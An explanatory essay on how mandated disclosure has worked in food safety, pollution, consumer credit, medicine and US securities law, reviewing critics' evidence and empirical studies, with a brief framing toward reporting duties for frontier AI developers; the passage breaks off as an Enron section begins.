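# Mandated disclosure in finance, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals: how it performed and what carries over to frontier AI

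## What mandated disclosure is and how it is supposed to work

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to someone outside the organisation that holds it. The information usually concerns a risk. It might be what a company owes, what a factory releases into the air, or how a drug performed in a trial. The US Congress required accurate labels on packaged food in 1906. In 1933 and 1934, after millions of Americans had lost their savings in the stock market crash, it required companies with publicly traded shares to report their finances to investors. Duties covering workplace chemicals, factory pollution and the nutritional content of food followed between 1983 and 1990. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares eighteen such policies, fifteen of them American, and its chapter *An Unlikely Policy Innovation* counts 133 new federal disclosure rules from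 1996 to 2005.

### Why companies stay silent

A company usually knows more about the dangers of its products than the people who buy them, work with them or live next to its plants. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Companies gain by advertising good news, but disclosing bad news hurts their sales and reputation, and even collecting it costs money. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) points out that journalists, consumer groups and competitors uncover some of the missing facts but cannot force a company to disclose anything. Only a government can require disclosure and make every company use the same measure, format and timetable.

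The economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how much damage this gap in information can do. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $7,000, and owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers work this out and drop their offers to $4,000, so the good cars go unsold even though people would have paid for them. A related problem, moral hazard, arises after a deal, when one side can't watch what the other does. For example, shareholders pay managers to run a company for them, but the managers may run it for their own benefit. Disclosing facts before a purchase helps with the used-car problem, while moral hazard calls for regular reports afterwards.

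Some economists think disclosure laws are unnecessary because the firm with the best safety record will publish it, and buyers will take silence from other firms as a bad sign. The next-best firm then has to publish too, and so on until only the worst firm says nothing and everyone knows why. This works only if buyers notice the silence, know that the firm has the information, and draw the right conclusion. Outsiders can't tell a firm that has never measured a hazard from one that is hiding it. Private parties also tend to produce too little information, because once it is out, anyone can use it without paying.

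### Publication, registries and confidential reports

The most familiar design is publication to everyone. Since 1998 Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, where customers can see it before they go in. Most disclosures of this kind are addressed only to "the public", and in practice people choose for themselves whether to read them. Many people never look at the original document and depend on an intermediary, such as an analyst, auditor, journalist or researcher, who reads it for them.

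A registry is a database in which each discloser files the same items in the same fields. A 1986 law, for example, requires US manufacturers to report to the Toxics Release Inventory each year how many pounds of each listed chemical each factory has released. The common format lets readers compare factories and notice missing entries. But readers have to look up the information themselves, and few people search a pollution database before choosing a house.

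In the third design, the company reports in confidence to a regulator. Early factory safety laws worked this way, requiring employers to record injuries and report them to the government but not to the workforce. An expert reader can handle far more detail than a member of the public can, and a company may be franker when its rivals and customers won't see the report. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator read the report or acted on it. Fung and colleagues exclude confidential reporting from what they call "targeted transparency", which covers only standardised facts released to a broad audience, so their findings apply most directly to publication and public registries.

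A right of access to government files narrows the difference between these designs less than one might expect. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gave anyone the right to request federal records, subject to exemptions. Fifteen years later, according to *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, 82% of requests came from businesses, 9% from the press and 1% from individuals or public interest groups.

### Disclosure is not permission

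Under a licensing system, a company may not start or continue an activity until a regulator agrees. The regulator needs information to decide, so licensing requires disclosure, often a lot of it. A government can also require disclosure without licensing. In that case, a company that truthfully reports a severe hazard has met its duty to disclose and can carry on unless another law stops it. Fung and colleagues draw a similar contrast between disclosure and technical standards or pollution taxes, which give a company a clear signal about what the government wants. Under disclosure, the signal has to come from readers, and neither they nor the company are required to act.

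That freedom suits some problems and not others. *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) uses the example of leaded petrol. Congress could have required a label showing the lead content and let drivers choose. It banned leaded petrol instead, because lead can damage children's nervous systems and legislators would not accept that some communities should breathe more of it than others. Informing the person who makes a decision may achieve very little when the harm falls on people who have no part in it, such as children who breathe the lead from other people's cars.

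Rules that keep products off the market also have drawbacks. An essay in The Regulatory Review, written in reply to critics of mandated disclosure, argues that minimum quality standards can deter new firms and remove cheaper options that some buyers would prefer, and that the data behind them may be no better than the data behind a disclosure. Governments often combine disclosure with direct restrictions. US banks must publish their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood, and regulators consider those figures when deciding whether to approve a bank's merger.

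### The action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil describe the intended workings of public disclosure as an "action cycle". Fung and colleagues set it out in six steps:

1. A government creates a disclosure system.
2. The system produces new information.
3. Users take the information into account.
4. Users act differently.
5. Disclosers notice the change and work out what it means for them.
6. Disclosers alter their products or practices.

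The Los Angeles restaurant grades changed the behavior of both diners and restaurants. Diners saw the grades, and some changed where they ate. Revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, a change owners would have noticed. Early research by Jin and Leslie, on which Fung and colleagues rely, found that kitchens became cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

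A disclosure policy can change behaviour without doing any good, so Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. Their example is nutrition labels, which Congress mandated to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. If shoppers ignore the labels, the policy has no effect. If they switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the policy has an effect but is not effective. It is effective only if their diets get healthier.

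They argue that disclosure succeeds when the information becomes "embedded" in decisions people already make. Users must find it valuable, have it when and where they make the decision, and understand it. Their response must in turn affect something the company cares about, reach the company in time to matter, and be intelligible. For example, a food manufacturer whose sugary cereal stops selling because of its label may misread the response and blame a rival's advertising. Of the eight US policies they examined most closely, they rated only two, corporate financial reporting and restaurant grades, as highly embedded for both users and companies.

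### How weak links compound

The cycle starts once the information exists. A fuller account has to start earlier, with what the law covers and whether the report is true. For a disclosure to change anything through its readers, five things must hold:

1. The duty covers the right fact. The 1990 nutrition labelling law exempted restaurants and fast-food outlets, where Americans spent about half their food budgets.
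2. The discloser reports that fact truthfully and on time. Some manufacturers cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it.
3. The recipient gets the report and understands it. One study found that workers grasped only about 60% of the safety sheets on workplace chemicals, and critics of disclosure regard failures of this kind as the rule.
4. The recipient can act. A worker who understands the sheet perfectly may have no other job to go to and no way of persuading managers to use a different chemical.
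5. The discloser changes its conduct in response. Car makers, with design cycles of three to four years, could not respond quickly when buyers turned away from models that rolled over.

*What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, another chapter of *Full Disclosure*, explains why so many disclosure laws are weak when first drafted. The burden of disclosure falls on a few companies, which have strong reason to lobby, while the benefits are spread thinly over a large public.

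Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five links holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If each of the five links in a disclosure regime works four times out of five, the regime fails about two times out of three. For it to work even half the time, each link would need a probability of about 0.87. Making one link perfect and leaving the others at 0.8 raises the regime's chance of working from 33% to 41%. If one link instead falls to 0.2, perhaps because recipients rarely have the power to act, that chance drops to about 8%, and improving the other four links, for example with better formatting, can't raise it above 20%.

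In practice, failures tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because a company with something to hide is more likely both to misreport and to resist change. Clustering raises the chance that the whole chain holds above 33%, up to 80% if all five links always fail together. But the failures are then concentrated among the companies that most need watching.

### Changes before anyone reads the report

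A duty to report can also change a company's behavior before anyone reads the report. After Congress passed the 1986 pollution law, but before the first reports came out, some large companies promised to cut their toxic releases by as much as 90%. They did this partly because they feared bad publicity and partly because the law made them add up their releases, often for the first time. Some chief executives who had to sign the reports said this was when they first paid attention to the total.

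The essay in The Regulatory Review describes other cases. When US water utilities had to tell customers about contaminants, large utilities reduced their total violations by 30% to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%, although households can rarely choose another water supplier. After Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, posted ratings of dialysis centres, patient deaths fell at the poorly rated centres, though the ratings did not change patient numbers. The water result is more persuasive. Centres that do badly in one period tend to do better in the next by chance alone, so the dialysis result needs a comparison group, and the essay doesn't mention one.

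The pollution record needs the same caution. Reported releases fell by half within ten years, but nobody systematically audited the figures, companies could change their estimating methods, and some may have moved to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic. When companies act because they anticipate disclosure, no reader has to understand and act on any particular report, but the rule must still require the right fact and companies must still report it truthfully. If a company can lower its reported figure without polluting less, fear of a bad figure may lead it to do only that.

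### Six questions for any regime

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also know far more about their products than outsiders do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. California, New York and Illinois have since placed reporting duties on these companies, and decades of mandated disclosure in finance, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals provide evidence of how such duties work in practice.

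Those regimes differ in almost everything, from their paperwork to their penalties. Six questions make them comparable.

- Who is the recipient? A letter grade suits a diner, and a reactor engineer at a regulator can use thousands of pages.
- What is the trigger, meaning the event, date or judgement that makes a disclosure due? US employers must give 60 days' notice of a plant closure, by which time they have normally made up their minds, and the notice comes too late for workers or unions to change the decision.
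- Who carries out verification? This means a check by someone other than the discloser, through an audit, an inspection or access to the underlying data.
- What stays secret, and from whom? Trade secrets and personal privacy are real interests, and companies also invoke them when the real worry is embarrassment.
- What is the sanction for silence or falsehood? The size of the fine matters less than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The pollution law carried a nominal penalty of $25,000 per violation; if a false report had a 2% chance of detection (an invented figure), the expected cost of filing one would be $500.
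- Who has the power to act on what the report contains? A licensing authority can shut a plant. A family living beside it may read every line of the emissions report and be able to do nothing except complain or move, and if they move, the company loses nothing.

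## Why critics say mandated disclosure fails

Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Carl Schneider, a professor of law and medicine at the University of Michigan, made a well-known and sweeping case against mandated disclosure in a 2011 law review article, which they expanded into a book in 2014. The book opens with the claim that mandated disclosure may be the "most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law" (quoted in Ben-Shahar's 2014 summary, *More Than You Wanted to Know*).

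Critics object to rules under which a lawmaker decides what people need to know to make a good choice, then requires a lender, doctor or seller to give them that information in a standard form. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, searched the statutes of three states and found several hundred such rules, covering sellers of caskets, dogs and mobile homes among many others. They accept that information sometimes helps people decide, but argue that these rules work only if lawmakers, disclosers and recipients each do several difficult things well, and that this rarely happens.

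### Why legislators like disclosure

A disclosure law often starts with what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call a "trouble story". A family loses its house to foreclosure, or a patient dies after a treatment she didn't understand, and the public wants something done. Requiring disclosure costs the government almost nothing, since those who must disclose pay for it. Supporters of free markets like it because it leaves prices and products alone, and people who care about autonomy like it because each person still makes the choice. Few politicians object, and the US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state the cost of a loan in a standard way, by 92 votes to none.

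Legislators nearly always face pressure to require more disclosure, because each new story about something going wrong gives them a reason to add an item to the form, and hardly anyone campaigns to remove one. Asking the public what to include doesn't help much to keep the form short. In one large survey, 76% of patients wanted to hear about every adverse effect of a treatment, however rare.

Mandated disclosure keeps its support even when it fails, because legislators can always conclude that they chose the wrong form of disclosure. American mortgage lenders already had to disclose a long list of things before the subprime crisis. Congress responded to the crisis in 2008 by requiring them, among other things, to give borrowers a new all-inclusive interest rate three days before the deal.

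### Why companies disclose too much, or too little

A company that wants to obey a disclosure rule may not know what to disclose. American doctors must tell patients what a reasonable person would consider significant in deciding on a treatment. Aspirin has more than twenty listed side effects, from heartburn to a ruptured stomach, and a doctor can't tell from the rule which ones to mention. When the duty is vague, it is safest to disclose everything. When hospitals had to explain how they might use patients' records, some produced six-page privacy notices in small print.

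Precise rules can go wrong too. The Federal Reserve wrote detailed regulations on how lenders should comply with the Truth in Lending Act. According to a legal scholar quoted by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, even the Federal Reserve's own pamphlets to help lenders comply failed to meet the requirements.

Other disclosers would rather not be understood, and they can easily comply with the rules without being clear. When US health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might affect treatment. European law required drug makers to describe all the adverse effects in a leaflet in each package. In one study, 40% of leaflets did not indicate how likely any of those effects was.

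The law on campus crime has several of these problems. It requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime figures every year. They must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident. They also report totals instead of rates, so a big college tends to look more dangerous than a small one. A college that encourages students to report crimes also has more crimes to publish. One campus official visited dormitories on the day the reports arrived and found bins full of discarded copies.

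### What borrowers, patients and shoppers understand

Ben-Shahar and Schneider rely most heavily on evidence about loans, medical consent and standard contracts.

The Truth in Lending Act made borrowers more aware of the annual percentage rate, the standard measure of what a loan costs, though better-educated and richer borrowers gained most of the extra awareness. Most borrowers still misread the rate, applying it to the amount they first borrowed instead of what they still owe. On a $1,000 loan at 10%, repaid in twelve equal monthly instalments, a borrower who makes this mistake expects to pay $100 in interest. The actual interest is about $55, because the debt shrinks every month. There is also little sign that loans became cheaper. One study of a 1988 law on credit card disclosures found no measurable improvement in interest rates.

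The evidence on medical consent is similar. Researchers studied conversations between doctors and outpatients and judged that only 9% of decisions met their criteria for a complete discussion. Explaining more has limited effect. Patients tested immediately after careful teaching commonly answer between a third and a half of simple questions correctly. In another study, researchers mailed people information about how their health plan paid its doctors, then repeated it by phone and quizzed them. Most still couldn't answer more than half the questions correctly.

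Many patients don't want to use the information. On a scale from 0 to 100, patients in one study scored 80 for wanting information and 33 for wanting to make their own medical decisions.

These findings show that people understand far less than the law assumes. They are weaker evidence that disclosure achieves nothing, because most of them compare people's knowledge with a full understanding of the subject rather than with what they knew before. A patient who answers 40% of the questions correctly after the conversation might have answered only 10% correctly before it. The credit card study is better evidence on this point because it looked at what borrowers paid.

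### How many people read a software licence

Some economists argue that most customers don't need to read contracts. If a few careful buyers read the terms and refuse bad ones, a seller who wants their business will improve the contract for everyone. This argument, called the informed-minority hypothesis, requires enough careful buyers for a seller to notice losing them.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tested whether those buyers exist by tracking the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. One or two of every 1,000 retail software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. An earlier draft of the study, cited by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, put the median time on the licence page at 29 seconds. The licences averaged more than 2,000 words, and few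 people can read even 150 words in that time.

If the same rate held for all 48,154 visitors, about 50 to 100 of them would have opened a licence, or roughly one person per company, which is too few for most sellers to notice. Comparing products online takes little effort, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was the work of reading and understanding the terms.

The result is strong evidence about cheap software but weaker evidence about bigger decisions, where a buyer could lose a house over a bad term. In an essay about the book, a contributor to The Regulatory Review adds that private lawyers write many online terms to protect their clients from lawsuits, and that comparing these with government-mandated disclosures mixes "apples with oranges". That is a fair objection to using licences to judge how well disclosure laws are written. But a shopper who won't open a contract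 seems unlikely to open a government-designed notice of the same length.

### Why simpler forms don't solve the problem

Ben-Shahar and Schneider give two reasons to expect little improvement from shorter, clearer forms placed where people will see them.

Critics say mandated disclosure fails partly because many of the facts are complicated. A writer who avoids technical words has to explain each idea at greater length, and a long form puts readers off. One carefully simplified guide for men with prostate cancer still needed a reading level that would exclude roughly half the population. Everyday words can also mislead. Under European guidelines, a "common" side effect affects 1% to 10% of people who take a drug. Patients took the word to mean about 45% on average, and doctors took it to mean about 25%.

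Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that making software licences more prominent had little effect on how many shoppers read them. Shoppers who did read a licence were just as likely to buy the product when the licence terms were one-sided.

The other reason is that disclosures pile up, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the accumulation problem. After the financial crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a better mortgage form, and it did well in laboratory tests. But borrowers completing a mortgage receive at least 50 forms, often totaling more than a hundred pages, and the Bureau's is only one of them. Each form comes from a law with its own purpose, and no single agency can reduce the total. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, compares people's attention to a common pasture that every lawmaker grazes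 without considering the others.

This is the critics' best argument, because it applies even to a well-designed form. But disclosures that take almost no attention, such as a single letter grade in a restaurant window, could still work.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades became a favourite example of disclosure that works. In a 2003 study, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They found that grading, which began in 1998, had reduced admissions by 20%.

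Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined that comparison with more hospital data and new figures on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the evidence did not support the 20% fall. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck Southern California in the years before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading.

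Ho and colleagues tested this by running the analysis on those other counties as if they had introduced grades, and found the same apparent effect. They also argued that the original study had misspecified its statistical model and left out the most common food-borne germ after salmonella. A few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so over a short period the timing of one outbreak can easily look like the result of a new policy.

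In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was clear only relative to central and northern California, and was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. The Southern California comparison matters most because those counties went through the same outbreak.

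The grades may still have affected health, since Ho and colleagues say that even their improved methods couldn't reliably detect a substantial effect. But the health benefit is unproven, and the previous section's account of the Los Angeles grades needs that correction. The evidence of cleaner kitchens also needs some caution because it rests on inspection scores, which can rise when inspectors become more lenient as well as when kitchens get cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time, and cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

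### When report cards changed who got surgery

Public hospital report cards show how patients of particular hospitals or surgeons fare. Hardly any patients use them. In one survey, fewer than 1% knew the rating of their own hospital or surgeon. Hospitals and surgeons did respond to the report cards, but not always in ways that helped patients.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe David Dranove and colleagues' 2003 study of cardiac surgery report cards, *Is More Information Better?* It found that providers became reluctant to treat severely ill patients. Healthier patients went to better-rated hospitals and sicker patients to worse-rated ones. Doctors moved towards more cautious but less effective treatments. Costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest.

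A simple example, with invented numbers, shows why a surgeon might turn patients away. Two equally skilled surgeons each operate on 100 people. Routine patients have a 1% chance of dying and severely ill patients a 6% chance. The first surgeon takes only routine cases and can expect one death. The second takes 50 of each:

(50 × 0.01) + (50 × 0.06) = 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 deaths.

The second surgeon's death rate looks more than three times as bad, and the quickest way to improve it is to refuse severely ill patients. Statisticians can adjust the ratings for how sick patients were, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider say decades of research have failed to make that adjustment complete. Some studies found that care improved after hospitals published their results, but the same selection of patients makes those findings hard to trust.

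In the report card study, providers changed their behaviour even though almost no patients knew the ratings. This counts against the idea that disclosure does nothing because nobody reads it. The study still damages the case for disclosure, because providers could improve their ratings without improving their care.

### What counts as failure

The law professor Richard Craswell replied to the 2011 article that anyone who claims disclosure has failed needs a benchmark. A rule can fall short of complete success without failing, and it may be worth having even if it helps only a few people. *Disclosure as Distribution*, an essay on the same debate, takes up these points.

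Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a form costs 10 cents per customer and that one customer in 200 uses it to avoid a $50 loss. The form does nothing for the other 199, but its average benefit is 25 cents per customer, so it is worth the money. If only one customer in 1,000 uses it, the average benefit falls to 5 cents and the form is a waste of money. To judge a disclosure, we therefore need to estimate what reading it is worth as well as how many people read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would also count the attention each form takes away from all the others.

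Craswell also separates two kinds of benefit. A "static" benefit is a better decision by the person who receives the information. A "dynamic" benefit comes when the company changes its behaviour because it has to disclose, as when the large water utilities in the previous section cut their violations. He says Ben-Shahar and Schneider systematically ignore dynamic benefits. Most of their evidence does concern what recipients know and choose, so it can't rule out dynamic benefits.

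Some people defend disclosure on moral grounds. If a patient has a right to know what a surgeon plans to do, the surgeon owes her an explanation even if it never changes her mind, so studies of her later decisions don't bear on that right. Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure by its costs and benefits, but *Disclosure as Distribution* points out that they haven't shown why that standard should take priority.

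### Can someone else do the reading?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider agree that intermediaries often give people better advice than official forms do. But they see intermediaries as a substitute for mandated disclosure, and say intermediaries can do their work without it. They also doubt that sophisticated readers can protect everyone else. If there were enough such readers, they argue, companies would already disclose voluntarily to win their business.

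That argument doesn't account for the fact that intermediaries can't force a company to hand over its data. Another contributor to The Regulatory Review points out that some businesses pay for favourable online reviews and that drug companies sometimes withhold bad trial results. An intermediary who depends on what companies volunteer will miss both.

Restaurant inspections offer a better model. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the City of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that showing official hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, and those restaurants became less likely to receive a second warning. Intentions may not match actual purchases, but the result shows how the city and Yelp can work together. Only the city could inspect the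 kitchens, while Yelp could show the scores to diners as they chose a restaurant. Ho likewise argues in *Fudging the nudge* that publishing detailed inspection data lets intermediaries check how well a food safety programme works.

### Disclosure in place of regulation

The contributor who raised the buried drug trials thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider have mistaken a symptom for the cause. In that writer's view, disclosure is often a "fig leaf" for regulation that legislators never passed. Companies can then use it to defend themselves, because a customer who received the terms has supposedly agreed to them.

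In one type of car sale, the dealer hands over the keys before any lender has approved the loan. The buyer stops looking for finance and may already have traded in her old car. The dealer can then come back with a more expensive loan or cancel the deal. A clearer disclosure form would still leave her in a weak position, and the contributor wants the law to stop sellers from trapping buyers this way.

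Both sides agree that passing a disclosure law lets legislators act as if they had solved a problem, but they disagree about what should happen next. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say a useless rule needs no replacement, though they accept that some problems will call for other regulation. Their critic thinks many of the markets they describe need stricter rules. Evidence that people don't read forms doesn't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show how much harm an unregulated company would do.

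### When the reader is a professional

In their 2010 draft, Ben-Shahar and Schneider largely set securities law aside because its disclosures are meant mainly for experts, who do use them. They were less careful in their later essay, where they listed the Securities Act of 1933 among the disclosure laws and then said that disclosure "does not work". The contributor who objected to the comparison with software licences gives tax returns and large financial institutions' reports to the Federal Reserve as examples of disclosure that seems to work. Officials with staff and legal powers read both. Neither example refutes the argument about consumers, but they show that it does not extend to readers like these officials.

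The critics' argument applies much less to professional investors and regulators, because reading disclosures is their job. Suppose a document takes ten hours to read and the reader's time is worth $100 an hour, for a total of $1,000. Nobody would spend that much time on the terms of a $40 program, but a fund manager with $50 million invested in a company recovers the $1,000 if reading the company's report improves the investment's value by 0.002%. A regulator can also ask questions, demand the underlying data and sometimes refuse permission, none of which a borrower signing a mortgage can do.

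Training also helps. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves explain that experts can handle far more information than beginners because they have built up a store of familiar patterns and learned which details matter. They use this to show why giving facts to a novice doesn't make her an expert, but it is also a reason to send complicated facts to experts.

Expertise has limits, though. In one experiment critics cite, professional racing handicappers grew more confident as they received more facts about each horse, but their predictions were no better with 40 facts than with 5, and their choices became less consistent. Specialists who choose health plans for large employers often used crude methods, and 12% based their decision on a single factor such as cost. The ethics committees that approve medical research are also supposed to be expert, but committees reviewing the same study disagree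 widely about what to tell its subjects.

Even a skilled reader can't make up for bad information. Legislators can ask for the wrong facts, and companies can bury the important ones or improve a published figure in ways that help nobody. A statistician who read every campus crime report couldn't say with confidence which colleges were safest, because colleges don't all count crimes the same way.

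## Securities disclosure: company reports to investors

In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public has to keep publishing facts about itself for years afterwards. Two laws set up this system. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new shares and bonds, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading between investors. The 1934 act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces both laws.

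Some states had already gone further. A 1911 Kansas law let officials stop a company from selling shares they considered unfair or worthless. Congress decided not to give federal officials that power. The SEC can delay a sale until the documents are complete, but it can't refuse one because the shares look like a bad investment.

### What companies file and who checks it

| Report | Trigger | Outside check |
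|---|---|---|
| Registration statement, including the prospectus given to buyers | The company wants to sell securities to the public | Audit of the yearly accounts; SEC staff read most first-time offerings |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | End of the financial year; due in 60 to 90 days | Full audit of the accounts |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | End of each of the first three quarters; due in 40 or 45 days | Accountant's review, but no audit |
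| Event report (Form 8-K) | A listed event, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor; usually due in four business days | Usually none |

Annual reports date from 1935 and event reports from 1936, according to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to loosen the quarterly reporting requirement. The requirements for interim reports have changed more often. The SEC began requiring quarterly sales figures in 1946, dropped them in 1953, introduced a short half-yearly report in 1955 and went back to quarterly reports in 1970. About 6,000 companies now file quarterly reports.

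In an audit, an independent accounting firm tests the company's records, for example by confirming balances with its bank, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present its finances fairly. In a quarterly review, which is much less thorough, the accountant says only whether they know of any important correction the figures need. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report.

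SEC staff read a selection of filings and write to companies with questions, and the SEC later publishes the letters. But the staff mostly work from what the company has written and don't audit its books. The company chooses and pays an accounting firm to do that.

### Liability for false statements

If a registration statement contains a false statement that a reasonable investor would consider important, buyers can sue the company without showing that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors, its auditors and the banks that sold the shares. Those defendants can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, so they have a reason to check the document before the sale.

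For other filings, investors generally have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. They don't have to prove that they read the filing, because in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court let investors argue that they had relied on a market price distorted by the false statement. The penalties are also much heavier than the fines in the 1986 pollution law. The SEC can seek fines, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

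### How a filing reaches people who never read it

Suppose investors expect a company to pay $5 a share every year indefinitely, and want a 10% return for the risk. They will pay

$5 / 0.10 = $50 a share.

The company then files a report disclosing that a large customer has left. An analyst at an investment fund reads it and cuts her forecast to $4.50 a year, which makes each share worth $45. Her fund and others sell until the price falls to $45. Someone who buys shares the next morning pays about $45 without having read the report.

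This is a version of the informed-minority argument, which failed for software licences because so few shoppers opened them. It works better for securities because everyone trades at roughly the same price, and one large fund can move that price.

This protection is limited because prices have to lag behind the filings at least a little. Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices always reflected everything in the filings, nobody could profit from reading them, and analysts would stop. The price also protects only people who haven't bought yet. Anyone who already owned the shares in the example has lost $5 per share.

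### How few people read, and how slowly prices respond

*The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) counted requests for annual reports on the SEC's public database from 2003 to 2012, excluding those that appeared to come from automated programs. The average company's report received only 28.4 requests in total on the day of filing and the day after.

That number leaves out people who read the report on the company's own website or through a paid data service, as many professionals do. The removed programs may also have been collecting text for investors. Still, the figure suggests that the price mechanism depends on a few readers, and a small company may have hardly any.

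Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen tested whether those readers notice changes in wording. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), they compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's reports from a year earlier. Most companies reuse most of their text. When a company changed a lot of it, the news was usually bad, yet its share price barely reacted when the report came out and then fell over the following months. An investor who bought the companies with the fewest changes and bet against those with the most would have beaten standard benchmarks by up to about 7% a year. Changes to the section on risks were especially informative, and a strategy based on them would have earned up to 1.88% a month.

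One example is Baxter International, a medical equipment company. Its February 2010 annual report contained new wording about regulatory problems with its infusion pumps, but its shares hardly moved. They fell sharply that spring, when the company cut its profit forecast and the US drug regulator ordered it to recall the pumps.

These returns are estimates before trading costs, and other funds have had good reason to copy the strategy since the paper came out, so the lag may now be shorter. Still, the result suggests that professional readers don't absorb everything in a filing. They react within seconds to a profit figure that they can compare with a forecast, but can apparently take months to react to a rewritten paragraph deep in the document.

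### Did the law help investors?

The economist George Stigler was an early doubter. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared new industrial shares issued between 1923 and 1928 with those issued between 1949 and 1955, following their prices relative to the market for five years. In both periods, the shares lost about a fifth of their value relative to the market in the first year. Price changes varied less between companies in the later period, which Stigler thought could mean that the law had kept riskier new companies out.

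In a reply the same year, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman argued that Stigler's data contained errors and that the corrected figures favoured the later period. Even with perfect data, the comparison would be weak, because a depression and a world war separated the two groups and no statistical adjustment can isolate the law's effect from theirs.

George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) used a better comparison. About 62% of the New York Stock Exchange companies he studied published their sales before the 1934 law, and the other 38% had to start. If the new information was valuable, shares in the two groups should have behaved differently after the law took effect, but Benston found no important difference.

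His result is good evidence that forcing these companies to publish their sales did little. It is weaker evidence about the whole law, because nearly all of these companies already published balance sheets and profits and employed outside auditors. If the threat of prosecution made every company more honest, both groups would have benefited, and comparing them would not reveal that benefit.

Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) studied a bigger change. Until 1964, the 1934 law's reporting duties applied mainly to companies listed on stock exchanges. Congress then extended them to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning directly between dealers. Their paper, *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compares these companies with similar listed companies that the change didn't affect.

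Shares in the companies with the most new disclosure duties gained between 11.5% and 22.1% relative to the others from the time officials proposed the law until it took effect. They also gained about 3.5% in the few weeks around the announcement that the companies had started to comply. The second estimate is more convincing because other events had less time to affect share prices. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the shareholders' gains came at the expense of insiders who had been running the companies for their own benefit, though such a transfer would still be a success for outside investors.

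*Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) studied much smaller companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system that displayed prices for shares not listed on an exchange. Starting in 1999, the Bulletin Board removed companies that didn't file reports with the SEC. More than 2,600 companies, about three-quarters of those that hadn't been filing, left for a less regulated market called the Pink Sheets.

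Bulletin Board companies that were already filing reports didn't have to do anything new, but their share prices rose and their shares became permanently easier to trade. This was probably because investors trusted the whole market more once the companies that didn't file had left. The rule therefore helped some companies and investors, but it pushed many other companies into a market where investors knew even less.

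I put more weight on the two later studies than on Stigler's or Benston's because they make cleaner comparisons and cover larger legal changes.

Mandatory disclosure seems to be worth the cost for fairly large companies that had disclosed little, but for very small ones the cost of filing can exceed the benefit.

### Enron

Enron, a Texas energy trading company, reported revenue of about $100 billion for 2000 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had submitted its reports on schedule, a leading accounting firm had approved its accounts, and more than a dozen Wall Street analysts followed it.

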